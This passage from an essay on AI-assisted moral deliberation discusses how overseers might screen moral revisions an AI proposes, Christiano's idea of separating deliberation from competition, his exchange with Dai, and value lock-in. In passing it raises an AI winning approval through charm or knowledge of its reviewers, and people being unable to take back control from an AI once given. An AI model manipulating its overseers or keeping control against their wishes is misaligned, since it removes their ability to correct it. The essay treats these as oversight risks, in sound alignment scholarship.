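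The trial may change the people who judge it, though. Doctors who have volunteered grim prognoses for a year may have come to see honesty differently, and Carlsmith's complaint about the altruist converted by a novel would then apply to their approval. So people who didn't take part should vote on renewal as well. Some revisions can't have a meaningful trial, because nobody can undo a death, and people could end a trial of giving up control over an AI only if the AI let them.

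Overseers could also require that people who have never discussed the question with the AI learn its argument, from a written version or from one another, and be able to restate it in their own words and defend it against critics. If approval depended on the AI's charm, its speed or its knowledge of a particular reviewer, the argument should be less persuasive when these people present it. Woolman's case against slavery passed this test, since other Quakers adopted it and presented it to people who had never met him. It also rested on a principle Quakers already professed, that people should treat others as they would want to be treated.

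Restatement has two flaws as a test. The case for eugenics would have passed, because thousands of educated people could state and defend it. A sound argument would also fail if it were too long or too strange for people to master. An AI that understood ethics much better than its overseers might have many such arguments, and the overseers would lose those corrections until someone found a simpler way to explain them.

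No single check has to be very accurate. If delay, trial and restatement each let through 85% of sound revisions and 47% of unsound ones, and their errors are independent, the three together let through about 61% and 10%, which is the screened policy in the table. If whatever passes one check also passes the others, the three do no better than one, letting through about 8 or 9 sound revisions and 42 unsound ones. Checks that fail for different reasons are therefore more useful than stricter versions of one check. Eugenics would probably have passed restatement and delay, since its supporters held their views for decades, but a panel that included people at risk of sterilisation might have stopped it.

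### Protecting deliberation from competition

These checks work only if people have time to use them. A developer that spends ten years considering a moral revision may lose its market to one that doesn't. Christiano proposes separating deliberation, in which people think and talk about what they want, from competition, which includes making money, campaigning and fighting wars. He fears that competition will speed up as AI systems take part in it, and that it will push people towards whichever ideas spread best.

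Two rivals, Alice and Bob, could agree to stop competing until they have worked out what they want. Christiano thinks this asks a lot, because they would have to halt warfare and any economic growth that might give one of them an advantage. He proposes that they "decouple" deliberation from competition instead. Alice and Bob would each have an aligned AI to earn money, protect them and gather influence while they deliberate at a human pace. When they knew what they wanted, they would tell their AIs how to use the influence. If the AIs shielded them well enough, the competition wouldn't affect their conclusions much.

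Christiano admits that persuasion doesn't fit neatly into this scheme, and he doesn't claim to have a clean solution. People need to talk to one another to deliberate well, but talking gives each of them a chance to manipulate the other. It also gives them a reason to become smarter quickly, or to rely on an AI they don't trust, in order to win. Alice and Bob could deliberate separately for a long time, but either might become hostile while they were apart, which could make it hard to negotiate in good faith. They could agree early not to use certain kinds of manipulation, but someone would have to define and enforce the agreement.

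He also worries that protection would remove a useful check on bad reasoning. A community that reasons badly normally loses out to people with more accurate beliefs, but under decoupling it would keep its resources whatever it concluded. He advises a protected group to notice where its choices would make it lose in open competition, and then to think carefully about whether it endorses those choices anyway.

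In the comments, Dai took this point much further, suggesting that human deliberation may have got as far as it has only because of competition. In his account, present standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest, or because societies adopted them to avoid conquest or to catch up in living standards. Without that pressure, beliefs could drift as clothing fashions do, since people hold them partly to signal loyalty or status. New technology can also unintentionally disrupt good habits, as he thinks cable news and social media have done. He also asked what would motivate people to reason carefully once AIs had taken over the struggle for status and careers.

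Christiano replied that he saw little evidence for permanent backsliding on a wide scale. Dai agreed that direct evidence would be hard to find, but said that severe backsliding was already happening. He had seen people in local policy debates weigh arguments by the speaker's race and sex, and people close to him had become certain that the 2020 US election was stolen. He couldn't talk them out of it. Dai estimated that people will lose well over 50% of the future's potential value through bad deliberation. Christiano guessed that they will lose 10% through failures that the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10% through harder ones. Neither derived these figures from data.

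The Quakers offer some evidence for Christiano's side. They were a fairly close-knit community with their own rules, and they corrected a serious moral error before most of the society around them. Heaven's Gate, which cut its members off much more thoroughly, is evidence for Dai's side. The difference may lie in what each group let in, since Quakers kept reading and kept trading and arguing with outsiders.

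Dai's argument seems stronger for factual errors than for moral ones. A community that misjudges its harvests goes hungry, and it can see from its neighbours' success what it got wrong. But communities that held slaves often grew rich, while the Quakers who freed theirs bore the cost. Competition rewarded the error there, so removing competition would not have removed the correction. Protected groups need to stay exposed to critics, but the critics don't need to be able to defeat them.

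Christiano and Dai disagree less about value lock-in, fixing values so firmly that later generations can't change them. Dai worries that people will accept bad ideas and then ask their AIs to lock them in. Christiano says his first 10% comes more from the power to lock in a bad view than from ordinary failures of reasoning, and he calls that power one of his largest concerns about AI even if alignment succeeds. A permanently closed policy is also a form of lock-in. In the example of 100 revisions, it would lose all ten sound ones for good, whereas a society that was closed for a generation would only delay them. If the Quakers of 1700 had been able to instruct an obedient and immortal AI to uphold their rules, Woolman might have found no one he could persuade to change them.

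Christiano is inclined to restrict some of the binding commitments that AI would make easy, and he accepts that this is paternalistic. The restrictions would stop Alice from ordering her AI to enforce her current opinions forever, even if she sincerely wanted to. They would also apply to people whose values are good now and who fear that a persuader will corrupt them later. As a compromise, such people could make a commitment that is slow to undo, such as one that can be reversed only if two panels approve, twenty years apart. A sound argument could eventually change it, but a persuader would have to win over both panels.
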